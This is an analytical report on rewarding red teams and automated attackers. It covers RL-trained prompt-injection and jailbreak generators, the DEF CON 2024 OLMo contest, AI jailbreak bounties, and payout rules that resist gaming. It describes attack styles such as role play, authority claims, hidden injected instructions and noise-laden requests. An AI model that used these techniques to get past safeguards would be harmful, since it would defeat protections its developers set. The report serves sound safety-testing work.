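OpenAI researchers tried to stop attackers from reusing one attack on many topics. Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning*, split the work in two. A language model first produced a long list of goals, each with a yes-or-no test for success. The attacker then received one goal at a time and made several attempts at it, with this reward:

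R = success × similarity to an example × style difference × brevity

The example is a sample attack for the assigned goal. The examples differ from goal to goal, so staying close to them keeps the attacker from writing the same message every time. This term applies only to the first attempt, and the style term applies only to later ones.

To measure style, the researchers take the embeddings of all the goals in a batch and find the directions in which they vary. They remove those directions from each attack's embedding, leaving a remainder meant to reflect how the attack works rather than its topic. The style difference is then:

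1 − (highest similarity between this remainder and that of any earlier attempt)

Like the novelty score in Rehse and colleagues' experiments, this compares each attack with the most similar earlier one. The brevity term was added because the attacker had learned to raise its diversity score by adding arbitrary text. Because the terms are multiplied, a very new but useless message gets almost no reward, whereas Hong and colleagues add their terms, so an unsuccessful attack can still be rewarded for novelty.

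The researchers trained attackers against GPT-4 Turbo and compared six methods, including their own version of Hong and colleagues' reward. Higher diversity numbers mean more varied attacks:

| Attacker | Overall diversity | Style diversity | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, shown one example | 0.24 | 0.67 | 1% |
| Trained on success alone | 0.02 | 0.05 | 96% |
| Hong and colleagues' novelty terms | 0.08 | 0.21 | 69% |
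| Assigned goals and examples | 0.11 | 0.31 | 89% |
| Several attempts, overall difference rewarded | 0.15 | 0.38 | 86% |
| Several attempts, style difference rewarded | 0.14 | 0.48 | 79% |

The 69% figure for the novelty terms is an average of three runs that varied enormously. The attacker in those runs was also at a disadvantage, because its novelty terms covered only the last ten batches, while Hong and colleagues compared each message with everything their attacker had written. Beutel and colleagues add that the attacks in those runs looked fairly uniform to a human reader despite their diversity score.

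The success rates also don't show whether attackers achieved their assigned goals, because this test counted an attack as successful if OpenAI's moderation software flagged the reply. Attackers trained to make several attempts achieved their goal only 3% of the time. The success term averaged the goal test and the moderation score, so an attacker could ignore the goal and still get up to half the reward, which is mostly what the attackers did. As a result, the attacks lost much of the variety that the list of goals was meant to provide.

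Diversity rewards can also make training unreliable. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) reports that adding one sometimes made attacks more varied and more successful on unfamiliar tasks, but that other runs collapsed and produced very poor attackers.

### Wording, strategy and weakness

An attack can be new in its wording, its strategy or the weakness it exposes. An attack with new wording reads differently but works the same way. One with a new strategy gets around the safeguards by another method, such as claiming authority instead of asking for role play. A new weakness needs a different fix, so the fix test would count only this third kind of novelty as a separate failure.

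Many strategies may exploit the same weakness, such as an agent following any instruction it finds on a web page, and one repair could stop them all. One strategy can also exploit two weaknesses that need different repairs. A very long conversation, for example, might push a model's safety instructions out of its context window, or it might gradually lead the model to stop following them.

Hong and colleagues rewarded new wording and new topics. Beutel and colleagues aimed for new strategies, but their style score can also reward wording. In another experiment, the attacker used indirect prompt injection, hiding instructions in material that the target read. In the published examples, the attacker trained for style varied its slang and sign-offs but made similar requests.

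### Rewarding strategies directly

Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, use a grid of 14 kinds of harm and 11 styles of attack, such as role play, misspelling and appeals to authority. Their system assigns the attacker one of the 154 cells and rewards it according to:

reward = harm × (probability that the harm is of the assigned kind) × (probability that the attack has the assigned style)

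This system has no novelty term. Repeating an attack in the same cell earns the full reward, but the system keeps assigning other cells. This is like giving each human tester a different topic, except that here four attackers divide the styles among them.

Against three targets, this method filled 96% to 98% of the grid. A GFlowNet attacker, trained to keep many good attacks in use instead of only the best, filled 74% to 80%, and an attacker trained on success alone filled 58% to 68%. The comparison favors this method because only its attackers trained on the grid. Coverage also counts cells whose best attack hardly worked. For the target Gemma-2-9B, the published totals imply an average harm score of about 0.62 in the filled cells. When another language model relabelled the styles, the total scores fell somewhat, but this method still came first.

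The grid rewards new kinds of harm and new strategies. But Wang and colleagues note that a style usually transfers easily from one kind of harm to another, so an attacker with one good trick could fill 14 cells. If a single fix stopped the trick everywhere, 13 of those cells would be duplicates. A strategy that isn't among the 11 styles has no cell of its own.

He and colleagues avoid a fixed list. After each successful prompt injection, a language model describes how the attack diverted the target. The system looks for recurring elements in these descriptions and builds a dictionary of strategies. Another model then judges how fully the dictionary explains each new attack, on a scale that the system converts to run from 0 to 1:

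novelty reward = success × (1 − how fully known strategies explain the attack)

If known strategies explain three-quarters of a successful attack, the attack earns a novelty reward of 0.25. A reworded repeat earns almost no novelty reward, though it still earns a separate reward for success. The system updates the dictionary only at intervals, so an attacker that finds a new strategy can collect the novelty reward for it repeatedly until the next update. The attacker might also mislead the model that writes the descriptions.

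To see whether the attacks were useful, the researchers trained targets to resist each attacker's finds and then tried three unfamiliar kinds of attack on them. They trained the targets in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by having them imitate correct behavior. The last two columns give the highest success rate of the three attacks on a small model, Qwen3-4B:

| Attacker | Successful attacks collected | Training tasks where an attack worked | Worst result after reinforcement learning | Worst result after imitation |
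|---|---|---|---|---|
| RL-Hammer | 4,282 | 33% | 27.5% | 15.0% |
| PISmith | 7,132 | 69% | 47.5% | 12.5% |
| PIPETTE | 8,299 | 71% | 20.0% | 2.5% |

A sponsor paying per finding would have paid 67% more for PISmith's findings than for RL-Hammer's, but reinforcement learning on PISmith's attacks left the target much more vulnerable than reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's. PIPETTE's attacks gave the best protection under both kinds of training, and again on a second model. The tests used only 40 tasks, so a difference of one task changes a result by 2.5 percentage points. PIPETTE also collected the most attacks, so strategy coverage may not explain the whole improvement.

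*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) rewards rare strategies first and then varied content, but only for attacks above a minimum level of effectiveness. This minimum is much like the quality floor that Walter proposed for human testers.

### Repairing the target during training

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) changes the target instead of adding another novelty term. The method periodically trains the target to refuse every attack found so far, then resets the attacker to its original state. Old attacks stop working, so they no longer earn a reward. This is close to running the fix test during the search, and it rewards new weaknesses more directly than comparing texts does.

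The researchers trained four small targets on attacks found by different attackers, then measured how often the targets resisted attacks from all the methods. On average, targets resisted 81.5% of attacks after training on those from an attacker rewarded only for success, and 82.9% when the attacker also had a novelty reward like Hong and colleagues'. That difference is well within the variation between runs. The average was 91.0% with a GFlowNet attacker and 99.7% when the system also repaired the target during the search. The repairs added only 6% to the computation.

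The result was even clearer when each method attacked a target trained on the other's finds. Attacks found with repairs succeeded 31.28% of the time against a target trained on the ordinary GFlowNet attacker's finds, while the rate in the other direction was 0.07%. So the first set covered nearly everything in the second, but not the reverse. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) uses the same kind of test. A sponsor could compare two red teams this way without deciding how many failures either had found.

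Repairing the target may not keep attacks varied forever. *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) found that updating the target delayed the narrowing of attacks, but by the 24th iteration the attackers were much like those facing a fixed target. Yun and colleagues' resets may help, since an attacker that starts afresh has no earlier attack patterns to return to.

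Repairs can also be too narrow or too broad, as in DARPA's contest. If the target learns to refuse only certain phrases, new wording earns a reward again. If it learns to refuse too broadly, attacks on other weaknesses also fail, and the attacker gets no reward for looking for those weaknesses. When He and colleagues trained a Llama model by imitation on RL-Hammer's attacks, the share of ordinary tasks it completed fell from 40% to 15%. The sponsor would therefore need to test normal functions after each repair, as DARPA did.

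| Method | What makes an attack count as new | Level it mainly rewards | A cheap way to collect the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Its words and meaning differ from earlier messages | Wording and topic | Add fluent, irrelevant text |
| Beutel and colleagues | It differs in style from earlier attempts | Wording and strategy | Change the slang |
| Wang and colleagues | It fits the assigned cell of a grid | Strategy and kind of harm | Use one trick for every kind of harm |
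| He and colleagues | Known strategies don't explain it | Strategy | Repeat a new strategy until the next update |
| Yun and colleagues | It works on the repaired target | Weakness | Reword an attack to get past a narrow repair |

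## DEF CON 2024: paying for a documented category of failure

Under most of the rules described so far, the sponsor has to sort out repeated findings. A bounty contest at the DEF CON hacking conference in August 2024 gave that job to the red team. To earn the larger of two bounties, a participant had to define a kind of failure and submit many examples of it, so repeated findings served as evidence for a single claim.

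The contest, Generative Red Team 2, ran for two days in Las Vegas. The target was OLMo, a language model from the Allen Institute for AI, combined with WildGuard, a filter meant to block harmful requests and replies. *To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) states that 495 participants wrote 200 reports and earned $7,400 of a $10,000 prize pool. DEF CON Franklin's *The DEF CON 32 Hackers' Almanack* gives the prize total as $7,850, shared by 48 people.

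### Flaws instead of vulnerabilities

One working attack usually proves that ordinary software has a security hole, but it proves much less about a language model, because the model's replies are partly random. If a model behaves properly 99% of the time, someone trying random prompts will find a failure in about 100 tries. McGregor, Anoke and Judd (2024), in *The Missing Section of LLM Model Cards*, point out that such a model could still produce billions of toxic replies. A developer who had to disclose every vulnerability might have to report billions of prompts separately, even if they all had the same cause.

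The organizers therefore asked for "flaws", meaning unexpected behavior outside the model's stated purpose and limits. The developers stated that purpose and those limits in a model card, a public document describing what the model is for and how well it performs. For example, the card stated that the model would refuse at least 95% of toxic questions about members of minority groups. One toxic answer doesn't contradict that, so a participant had to show that the model refused some kind of question less often than the card stated, or that the card lacked a warning about a hazardous use.

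This changes the fix test, because the repair could be a new sentence in the model card. Two findings were effectively duplicates if one change to the card covered both.

### The rules changed after half a day

The previous year's contest had rewarded single examples of bad behavior. Before the 2024 event, AI Village, the volunteer group that ran the contest, published *Strategies for GRT2 Participants*, in which the judges warned that they weren't interested in small collections of jailbreaks. Many participants submitted them anyway.

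AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* reports that after half a day of judging, the organizers raised the bounty from $50 to $500 for showing that the model card needed changing. They also added a $50 tier for a single valid prompt that made the model contradict the card. To move up to the $500 tier, a participant had to submit more diverse prompts that established a clearly defined category.

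The judges then regraded every report and paid more than 20 of the smaller bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. McGregor and colleagues explain that participants could mass-produce jailbreaks and claim $50 for each, so 200 would have used up the prize pool. By the end of the first day, the organizers had barred jailbreaks from the lower tier. A jailbreak could still earn $500, but only with evidence of a more general failure.

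On the second day, participants heard that a substantial flaw would need hundreds of samples and a statistical argument. This seems to have been a stricter description of the $500 tier rather than a third price. In practice, the judges asked for at least 20 different prompts, and participants could run each one many times.

### How two winners changed their approach

Dustin Farley, who was new to testing AI, spent the first day on single prompts. In AI Village's *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, he recalls that the judges asked him which model card statement he was disputing, what failure rate it gave and what rate he had observed. He earned four $50 bounties that day. After the rules changed, he worked until 3 a.m. on one type of attack, running 20 prompts 25 times each.

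The judges wanted still more data, so Farley added prompts and showed which versions worked well, less well or not at all. The report earned $500 and led to a new entry in the model card. It warned that adding noise to a malicious request could reduce the refusal rate from 90% to between 66% and 72%. He finished with two $500 bounties, seven $50 bounties and a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. His total of $2,350 was almost a third of what McGregor and colleagues say the contest paid out. They believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments, and wouldn't have produced the better reports without the stricter rule.

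Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at the think tank CSET, also began with a jailbreak. He then realized that the real target was the model card, which didn't mention legal advice. He first tried to get OLMo to agree with common legal misconceptions, but he had to read every reply closely to tell whether it was wrong. He switched to asking for summaries of laws that didn't exist, so any summary had to be invented.

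He submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges asked for 20, and he produced the other 12 mostly by asking about different imaginary legal documents. His report won the prize for best single submission, and the developers added a warning about professional advice to the card.

Those extra prompts were a small parameter sweep. If each prompt had been paid for separately, someone could easily have earned more by changing the name of a fictional law, but here all 20 prompts supported one claim. AI Village's *Rubric* explicitly accepts this kind of data. It describes a test that puts different song titles into the same request for lyrics, and calls the dataset probably sound, though not the best possible test. The duplicates here helped measure how often a failure occurred, whereas those in DARPA's contest helped test repairs.

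### Twenty samples and three hundred

Suppose the model card gives a failure rate of 10% for malicious requests, and a participant claims that the model does worse on one kind of request. The participant tries 20 different prompts and the model fails on 4, or 20%. That is twice the stated rate, but it could easily be luck, because the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the data) runs from 8% to 42%, which includes 10%. If the model fails on 60 of 300 different prompts, the observed rate is still 20%, but the interval runs from 16% to 25%, so the result contradicts the card.

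These are Wilson intervals, which remain fairly accurate for small samples, where the formula in most introductory textbooks can mislead badly. If the model failed on none of 20 prompts, the textbook formula would give an interval from 0% to 0%, as if failure were impossible, while Wilson's gives 0% to 16%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) advises against the textbook formula for tests with fewer than a few hundred samples.

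Both methods assume that the samples are independent, but runs of the same prompt tend to give similar results. A correction from survey statistics, which *GYROval* (2026) discusses for language-model tests, allows for this:

effective samples = total samples / (1 + ρ(m − 1))

Here *m* is the number of runs per prompt and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same prompt. The runs of a prompt count as *m* separate observations if ρ is 0 and as a single observation if ρ is 1.

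| Evidence | Observed failure rate | Effective samples | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 prompts, one run each | 20% | 20 | 8% to 42% |
| 300 prompts, one run each | 20% | 300 | 16% to 25% |
| 20 prompts, 15 runs each, ρ = 0.7 | 20% | 28 | 9% to 38% |
| 20 prompts, 15 runs each, ρ = 1 | 20% | 20 | 8% to 42% |

Rerunning the same prompts soon stops helping, because each prompt counts for at most 1/ρ samples, or about 1.4 if ρ is 0.7. Farley's 500 runs of 20 prompts would then count as about 28 samples. Even so, if the failure rate was near 30%, as in the new model card entry, the interval would start at about 16%, well above the stated 10%.

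The correction therefore works like paying less for each further repeat, except that the discount depends on how similar the results are. Prompts that differ only slightly need the same treatment. For this reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) treats all paraphrases of a question as one unit. It also cites a finding that the standard errors reported for typical language-model tests are 40% to 60% too small, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

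### How a category can mislead

The contest's software logged every prompt and reply, so participants couldn't submit only the failures, but they could still choose which prompts to run. OLMo was openly available, so a participant could have tried thousands of prompts on a private copy, then run the worst 20 on the official system. The measured rate would be correct for those 20 prompts but much too high for the category they were meant to represent. A sponsor could check by writing new prompts that fit the participant's definition and measuring the rate again.

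A participant can also search for a group on which the model happens to do badly. The judges encouraged people to look for groups whose poor results are hidden by average scores, which is a good way to find real problems. But Shea-Blymyer asks whether the card should change if the model refuses only 90% of toxic questions about left-handed people. If someone tests 20 groups, with a 5% chance of a false alarm in each test, there is a 64% chance that at least one group will appear to contradict the card even when the model meets its stated rate for all of them. Testing that group again with new samples would expose most such flukes.

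The $500 tier also gives participants a reason to define categories too broadly. Suppose the 300 prompts in the example all ask for medical advice. The model fails on 50 of 100 questions about drug doses, but on only 10 of the other 200. The overall rate is still 20%, and "gives unsafe medical advice" sounds more important than "gets drug doses wrong". The sponsor might add a general warning about medicine without learning that dose questions account for most of the failures. Farley avoided this in his other $500 report by giving separate rates: 35% for cybercrime requests in general, and at least 50% for one type of attack code.

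As with other rules that pay per cluster, a team can earn more by splitting one category into several. If it divided the 300 prompts into five groups of 60, with 12 failures in each, every group would have an interval from 12% to 32%. All five would contradict the card, and the team could claim $2,500 instead of $500. With 15 groups of 20, none would contradict it, so the need for evidence limits splitting. But a team with a program that writes prompts cheaply can produce more of them. The sponsor can respond by changing the card more broadly. For instance, the warning about professional advice would probably have covered a later report on tax advice.

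A disclaimer, like a software patch, can be too broad. If a model card warned against relying on the model for anything, every later report would be a duplicate, but the model would be no safer.

Prompt categories may also not match the defects behind the failures. While judging, the panel discovered that WildGuard's connection to OLMo was more permissive than intended. When WildGuard detected a harmful request, the system prompted OLMo again with an added instruction to refuse, instead of sending an automatic refusal. McGregor and colleagues say that many reports directly or indirectly reflected this setup. Participants couldn't see it, so they may have documented several categories of failure that a single settings change would have reduced or stopped.

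### Failures too rare to measure

A failure that occurs once in 1,000 tries has only a 26% chance of appearing at all in 300 samples. It also wouldn't contradict a card that allows a 10% failure rate, however much harm it could do. The $50 tier offered payment for a single example, unless it was a jailbreak.

A participant can sometimes get around this by finding what triggers the failure. If one unusual type of request causes it nearly every time, the participant can define a narrow category with a high failure rate. This doesn't help when the same prompt fails only occasionally.

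Other bounties have similar thresholds. OpenAI, for example, requires attacks that hijack its AI agents to work at least 50% of the time. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* objects that a single success can do substantial damage, for example if it helps a terrorist group develop a weapon. The objection is strongest for severe failures where an attacker can keep trying until one attempt works. A sponsor could keep the statistical requirement for ordinary failures and pay for a single logged example of a sufficiently severe one.

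### The cost of judging

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The judges started with quick checks and examined a report fully only if it passed them. They sent most reports back at the first stage, but still spent two days explaining the rules, requesting more data and deciding which replies were harmful. Bounties averaged $37 per report submitted, so the judges' time may well have been worth more than the prizes.

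Some reports made claims that didn't match their own data, which the judges discovered only through spot checks. Others needed specialists, such as lawyers. The software didn't let participants label each reply as safe or unsafe, and McGregor and colleagues think that feature would have been the most useful addition. Shea-Blymyer's fictional laws reduced the judges' work because they didn't need to research whether each summary was accurate.

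Measures to save judging time can hide failures. The organizers began requiring reports in English because the judges had trouble grading replies in languages such as Japanese and Korean. Shea-Blymyer had won his first bounty for a jailbreak that switched between languages, so the new rule excluded a weakness already found in the contest. Farley missed a possible bounty because he ran out of time to count the results for his last report.

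AI can now write such reports far faster than people can check them. Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* reports that the open-source project curl ended its bounty program in January 2026 after a surge of unreliable submissions, including AI-generated ones. McGregor and colleagues suggest filtering participants by their past record, though that would have made it harder for a newcomer like Farley to take part.

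### Bounties for universal jailbreaks

Anthropic and OpenAI avoid some of this work by defining the category themselves. Both run private bounty programs for universal jailbreaks, which must work across a whole set of questions about biological threats. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) offers up to $35,000 for each novel jailbreak, depending on how detailed and accurate the answers are. OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled its reward to $50,000 in July. Under the April terms in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), a single prompt had to get answers to all five questions, and only the first success earned the full reward. A tester who uses one trick on every question therefore gets one payment. But a trick that works only on the most dangerous question may earn only a small discretionary award from OpenAI, and Anthropic does not promise to pay for it. Anthropic's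 2026 draft severity scale for cyberattack jailbreaks is more flexible. It scores breadth by degree, and reviewers can raise the rating of a narrow jailbreak if even one of its outputs is severe enough.

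## How the schemes compare when a red team tries to game them

The payout rules are easiest to compare on the same findings, so the warehouse robot is useful again. One team, the sweeper, submits 300 failures: 270 from sun glare, 25 from late braking on a wet floor and 5 from a planner that ignores low objects. Its rival submits eight failures with eight causes, including those three. Every rule pays $100 a unit, but the rules count different units:

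| Payout rule | Sweeper | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Per finding | $30,000 | $800 |
| Per true cause | $300 | $800 |
| Per true cause, each repeat worth half the last | $594 | $800 |
| Per true cause, shared between the teams by Code4rena's formula | $128 | $628 |
| Per category with at least 20 examples | $200 | $0 |
| Per cluster, with glare split into nine sun-angle bins | $1,100 | $800 |
| The same nine bins, each repeat worth half the last | $2,194 | $800 |
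| Per cluster, with every failure labelled "collision" | $100 | $100 |
| Per finding, scaled by novelty in ten parameters | $18,800 | $700 |

In the sharing row, a sole finder gets $100 and two finders get $42.50 each. In the last row, the nth finding earns $100 × n^(−1/10), because the typical distance to the nearest earlier finding shrinks roughly in proportion to n^(−1/10) when all ten parameters vary freely. If the sweeper keeps the sun low and varies only the other nine parameters, it still collects about $17,900.

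The rival found more than twice as many causes as the sweeper, and it earns more under every rule that pays by true cause. But if one of the sweeper's causes is mistakenly split into nine bins, the sweeper earns more. That error adds $800 to the sweeper's pay under one payment per cluster, and $1,600 under the rule that halves the pay for repeats.

If the sponsor labels every failure "collision", it pays and learns very little. The rival's eight causes count as one, and the sweeper's low-object failures are indistinguishable from the other collisions.

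If the category rule uses the minimum of 20 examples that the DEF CON judges asked for, the sweeper's five low-object failures are too few to document a category. The rival earns nothing until it runs a small sweep around each of its eight failures.

### The cheapest exploits

Under a grouping rule, the easiest way for a team to earn more is to vary a detail that changes the grouping but has nothing to do with the defect. A sweeper that knows the nine sun-angle bins can earn $900 with only nine glare failures, one in each bin. If a language model groups failures by their written causes, the team may be able to earn more just by describing the same failure in different ways. Grouping also hides some distinct failures, mostly rare ones that look like common ones from the outside. Trial repair hides distinct defects in fewer cases, because it merges two only when one patch stops both.

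When pay shrinks with each duplicate, the easiest way to game the scheme is to open a second account. This would raise the sweeper's pay for the three shared causes from $127.50 to $144.50 and cut the rival's total from $627.50 to $572.25. Failures that are both obvious and serious are the most likely to go unreported, because everyone expects to share the payment for them.

Teams can also gain by joining forces. The sweeper and the rival together earn $755 if they report separately and $800 if they report as one team. Code4rena says one goal of its judging system is to encourage auditors to form teams, and joint reporting does reduce the number of duplicates to judge. But the sponsor no longer learns that two groups found the same defect independently, which would have suggested that attackers could find it too.

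Prizes based on rank have a similar weakness. Zanolini and Le applied the published prize schedule of QSB, a contest to speed up a defense against quantum attacks, to the record of one track. In one period, a solver who split the same work between two identities would have taken both first and second prize, winning $9,600 instead of $6,000. They don't claim that anyone did this.

Novelty scores are easiest to exploit when they compare parameters, because a red team can randomly vary the irrelevant ones. Comparing behavior prevents this, but then a new defect that causes a familiar swerve earns almost nothing. Under a category rule, a red team gains most by splitting one category into the smallest parts that still pass the statistical test. The rule also hides failures that are too rare to pass the test.

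### Five differences between the cases

| Case | Who decides that two failures are the same? | When? | Does the red team know the rule? | What does a duplicate cost its sender? | Does the sponsor keep duplicates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing with AFL | Software, from code coverage | On arrival | Yes | Nothing | No |
| DARPA's contest | Organizers, from patches and signatures | After the round | Mostly | Some time value for a proof, accuracy for a patch | Yes, to test patches |
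| Agent failures (ProbeAgent) | A language model | After collecting failures | Nobody earns money from it | Nothing | Yes, as supporting examples |
| Audit contests (Code4rena) | A judge | During or after the contest | Yes | Nothing from the same account; 15% from a second account if nobody else found the bug | Yes, with one chosen for publication |
| Driving contest, 2024 | A formula for roads and driving | After all the runs | Partly, since clusters depend on rivals | A lower score for evenness | Yes, in the score |
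| Human testers paid for novelty | Software, from embeddings | At once | They see the score | Only effort, since the best reply in each chat counts | Yes, for later comparisons |
| Attackers trained for novelty | Usually software, from embeddings | During training | Training adapts the attacker to it | A lower reward | Usually, for later comparisons |
| DEF CON 2024 | The participant proposes, the judges accept | During the event | Yes, but it changed after half a day | Nothing | Yes, as evidence |

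AFL's rule would be the easiest to exploit for money, because an operator knows the rule, learns immediately whether a crash counted as unique, and loses nothing by trying again. Once AFL has discarded a crash, nobody can use that crash to discover that the grouping was wrong.

Under DARPA's AIxCC *Procedures & Scoring Guide V2* (2025), a system could ask during the round whether its proof had passed verification, but the organizers grouped the proofs only after the round ended. A team could therefore correct a broken proof without learning how to make a duplicate look new. Drastic Watermelon reports that some audit platforms have also begun to delay judging or reveal only part of the results.

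The sponsor should probably publish the rule, because honest teams need to know what they will earn, but it can choose the details of the test later. In ECDSA.Fail, another contest that Zanolini and Le studied, a hash of each submitted circuit determined the inputs for testing it. Contestants could keep changing a number that had no effect on the circuit until they got favorable inputs, and 19 of 400 accepted submissions were made this way. Zanolini and Le therefore recommend drawing the inputs after submission. Likewise, the warehouse sponsor could announce that it will rerun each failure with changed settings, then choose the changes at random after teams submit their findings.

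### Rewards that resist copying

Economists have studied a closely related problem: how to divide a joint reward when a participant can pretend to be several people. *Replication Robust Payoff Allocation in Submodular Cooperative Games* (Han, Wooldridge and colleagues, 2020) compares three standard methods. The Shapley value pays each participant their average contribution over all the orders in which participants could arrive. The Banzhaf value pays each participant their average contribution to all possible groups of the others, weighting each group equally. Leave-one-out pays each participant what the whole group would lose without them.

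The result assumes that a participant never adds more value to a larger group than to a smaller group contained in it, and that a copy adds nothing to a group that already contains the original or another copy. Suppose participant *i* makes *k* copies and collects all *k* + 1 payments. Under the Shapley value, *i*'s total never falls as *k* grows, and it approaches the value *i* would produce alone. Under the Banzhaf value and leave-one-out, the total never exceeds what *i* would receive without copying, and it approaches zero as *k* grows.

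The theorem applies directly to red teams if a group's value is $100 for each distinct cause it has found. When n accounts report the same cause, the Shapley value gives each of them $100/n. The Banzhaf value gives each $100/2^(n−1), which is exactly the halving rule proposed for bug bounties. Leave-one-out gives $100 to a sole finder and nothing to anyone once there are two. For the three causes that both warehouse teams found, the sweeper would earn:

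| Sweeper's accounts | Shapley | Banzhaf | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $150 | $150 | $0 |
| 2 | $200 | $150 | $0 |
| 3 | $225 | $112.50 | $0 |
| 10 | $273 | $3 | $0 |

Leave-one-out resists copying, but it would be a bad way to pay a red team, because two teams that report the same dangerous defect would both get nothing for it.

Han and colleagues also consider copies with small changes. If an altered copy appears to add at most ε to any group that already contains another copy, the changes increase the cheat's total by at most (k + 1)ε compared with exact copies. This limits the gain from extra accounts when ε is tiny, but the sponsor still has to recognize duplicates. If the sponsor mistakes each altered glare failure for a new cause, ε is $100 and the guarantee is worthless.

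With a $1 million bounty and 20 reports, the halving scheme would pay each reporter $1.91. In *Argus*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2021) designed an alternative for people who report pirated films and software. Earlier reporters get more, and every reporter is guaranteed a minimum. In the same case, the first reporter gets $100,000, the fifth $6,250, the tenth $196 and the eighteenth $1.07. They also prove that the limit on a reporter's payment has to halve with each later place in the queue if no one is ever to profit from using extra identities. The sponsor can therefore choose which reporters are paid less to deter copies, but cannot avoid paying some of them less. Paying by order also brings back the race to report first.

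All of this assumes that two failures are either the same or different. In *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025) study near-copies, using the distance between items to decide how much weight they should share. Their main application is combining many AI benchmark tasks into one score, where ten similar tasks shouldn't count ten times as much as one.

Three reasonable requirements conflict. Near-copies should together get about the weight the original would get alone, items in symmetrical positions should get equal weights, and almost identical items should get almost equal weights. Suppose a sponsor divides $1,200 among one low-object failure and three nearly identical glare failures. The first two requirements give $600 to the low-object failure. If the three glare failures are equally far apart, they get $200 each. If two are much closer to each other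 than to the third, those two get $150 each and the third gets $300, which violates the third requirement because all three are nearly identical. A team that owns the close pair could raise its pay from $300 to $400 by moving its findings apart by a trivial distance.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer relax the first requirement by letting a near-copy change the weights of its neighbors but have almost no effect beyond a chosen radius. Many glare failures therefore wouldn't reduce the pay for the low-object failure if it were far enough away. But the user has to supply the distance, and with one based on ten parameters, most of the glare failures would not be neighbors.

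### Paying for progress and charging for guesses

Splitting needs a different defense from copying. Some rules pay for each step according to the score before and after it. Zanolini and Le prove that, when scores are exact, such a rule removes the gain from both splitting and merging only if it pays the difference between two points on a price curve fixed in advance.

A warehouse sponsor could use the robot's failure rate as the score and pay $10 for each percentage point that a repair removes. Repairing the glare defect would earn $270, the wet-floor defect $25 and the low-object defect $5. Nine partial repairs for glare would still earn $270 in total. But $5 is too little for a defect that might injure a kneeling worker, and the rival would earn nothing for any of its other causes that never appear in the test settings. The sponsor would need to weight failures by severity before calculating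 the rate.

A red team can also exploit random grouping errors. Suppose a language-model judge has an independent 5% chance of wrongly accepting each duplicate as new. The sweeper has 297 duplicates, so it can expect about 15 extra payments, raising its expected total from $300 to about $1,785. Zanolini and Le studied this problem for contests with noisy scores and proved that if random error can make a useless submission look like any real one, a rule that never takes money back must either pay for useless submissions on average or pay for nothing.

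Their remedy is to charge a fee per submission that at least equals the average amount an attempt earns by luck. In the warehouse, that fee would be $5, so the sweeper would pay $1,500 in fees and keep about $285, while the rival would keep $760 of its $800. In Zanolini and Le's simulation, a cheat with 100 useless submissions made $6,172 without a fee and about nothing with a fee of $61.78.

The fee works only if the sponsor knows how often the judge errs. When the simulated cheat's submissions were twice as noisy as the sponsor planned for, the cheat made $10,036 despite the fee. A red team could also make the judge err more often by writing misleading explanations. If the error rate rose to 20%, the sweeper would keep about $4,740 after fees.

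### Combining the remedies

A sponsor could start by setting a quality floor and grouping failures by cause. It would accept a warehouse failure only if the failure recurs on replay and the robot hits something above a minimum speed, so teams couldn't earn money from harmless oddities. It would then use its own reruns as well as the team's explanation to group the failures. Researchers have trained automated attackers with a minimum level of effectiveness, but the human testers in Walter's experiments had no quality floor.

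The sponsor could also require a team that claims a new cause to show which failures fall outside it. Huang and colleagues define a failure mode as a description, failures that support it, and contrasting failures that it must not match. Their "stops without delivering the file" description must exclude an agent that tried to write the file and failed. In the warehouse, a team that claimed "glare at 10 degrees" as a separate cause would have to name a glare failure at 20 degrees as a contrast. If one repair stopped both failures, the sponsor would reject the claim.

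Next, the sponsor would check random pairs of findings, some from the same cluster and some from different clusters, to see whether one repair or one change to the scene stops both. This would catch splitting errors quickly. With glare split into nine equal bins, about 80% of random pairs from different clusters share a cause, so checking five pairs would almost certainly expose the problem. Merging errors are much harder to catch. In a cluster of 270 glare failures and 5 low-object failures, only 3.6% of random pairs have different causes, so the sponsor would have to check 83 pairs for a 95% chance of finding one. It should therefore make most of its checks inside large clusters, perhaps starting with the members least like the rest. ProbeAgent uses a model's judgments of sampled pairs to set its thresholds, but none of the cases in the table used random checks to correct a bill.

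Checks will miss some cases where different defects were merged into one cluster, so the sponsor should keep all duplicates and replay them after each repair. Suppose the sponsor has put all 300 of the sweeper's failures in one "collision" cluster and paid $100. Fixing the glare defect stops 270 of them, so the sponsor reopens the cluster and pays for a second cause. Fixing the wet-floor defect leaves five failures, so the sponsor pays for a third. The sweeper receives the correct $300, and the engineers see the low-object defect. At the speed of Kim's simulations, replaying all 300 failures would take less than nine minutes.

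Nobody in these cases reopened a cluster and paid the finder again, though DARPA came closest. Its guide calls proofs of the same vulnerability "duplicates" when it discusses points and "variants" when it discusses testing patches, and states that the two sets are equivalent. DARPA used these proofs to grade patches. *SoK*, the study of DARPA's contest, reports that two finalists also ran a fuzzer briefly on the patched program to look for incomplete repairs.

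Reopening works only for failures the team has submitted, and a fee discourages teams from submitting them all. If each submission costs $5, the sweeper might submit one collision and delete the other 299, including all five low-object failures. The sponsor could let teams upload suspected duplicates to an archive for free. Those findings would earn nothing unless a later repair showed they had a different cause.

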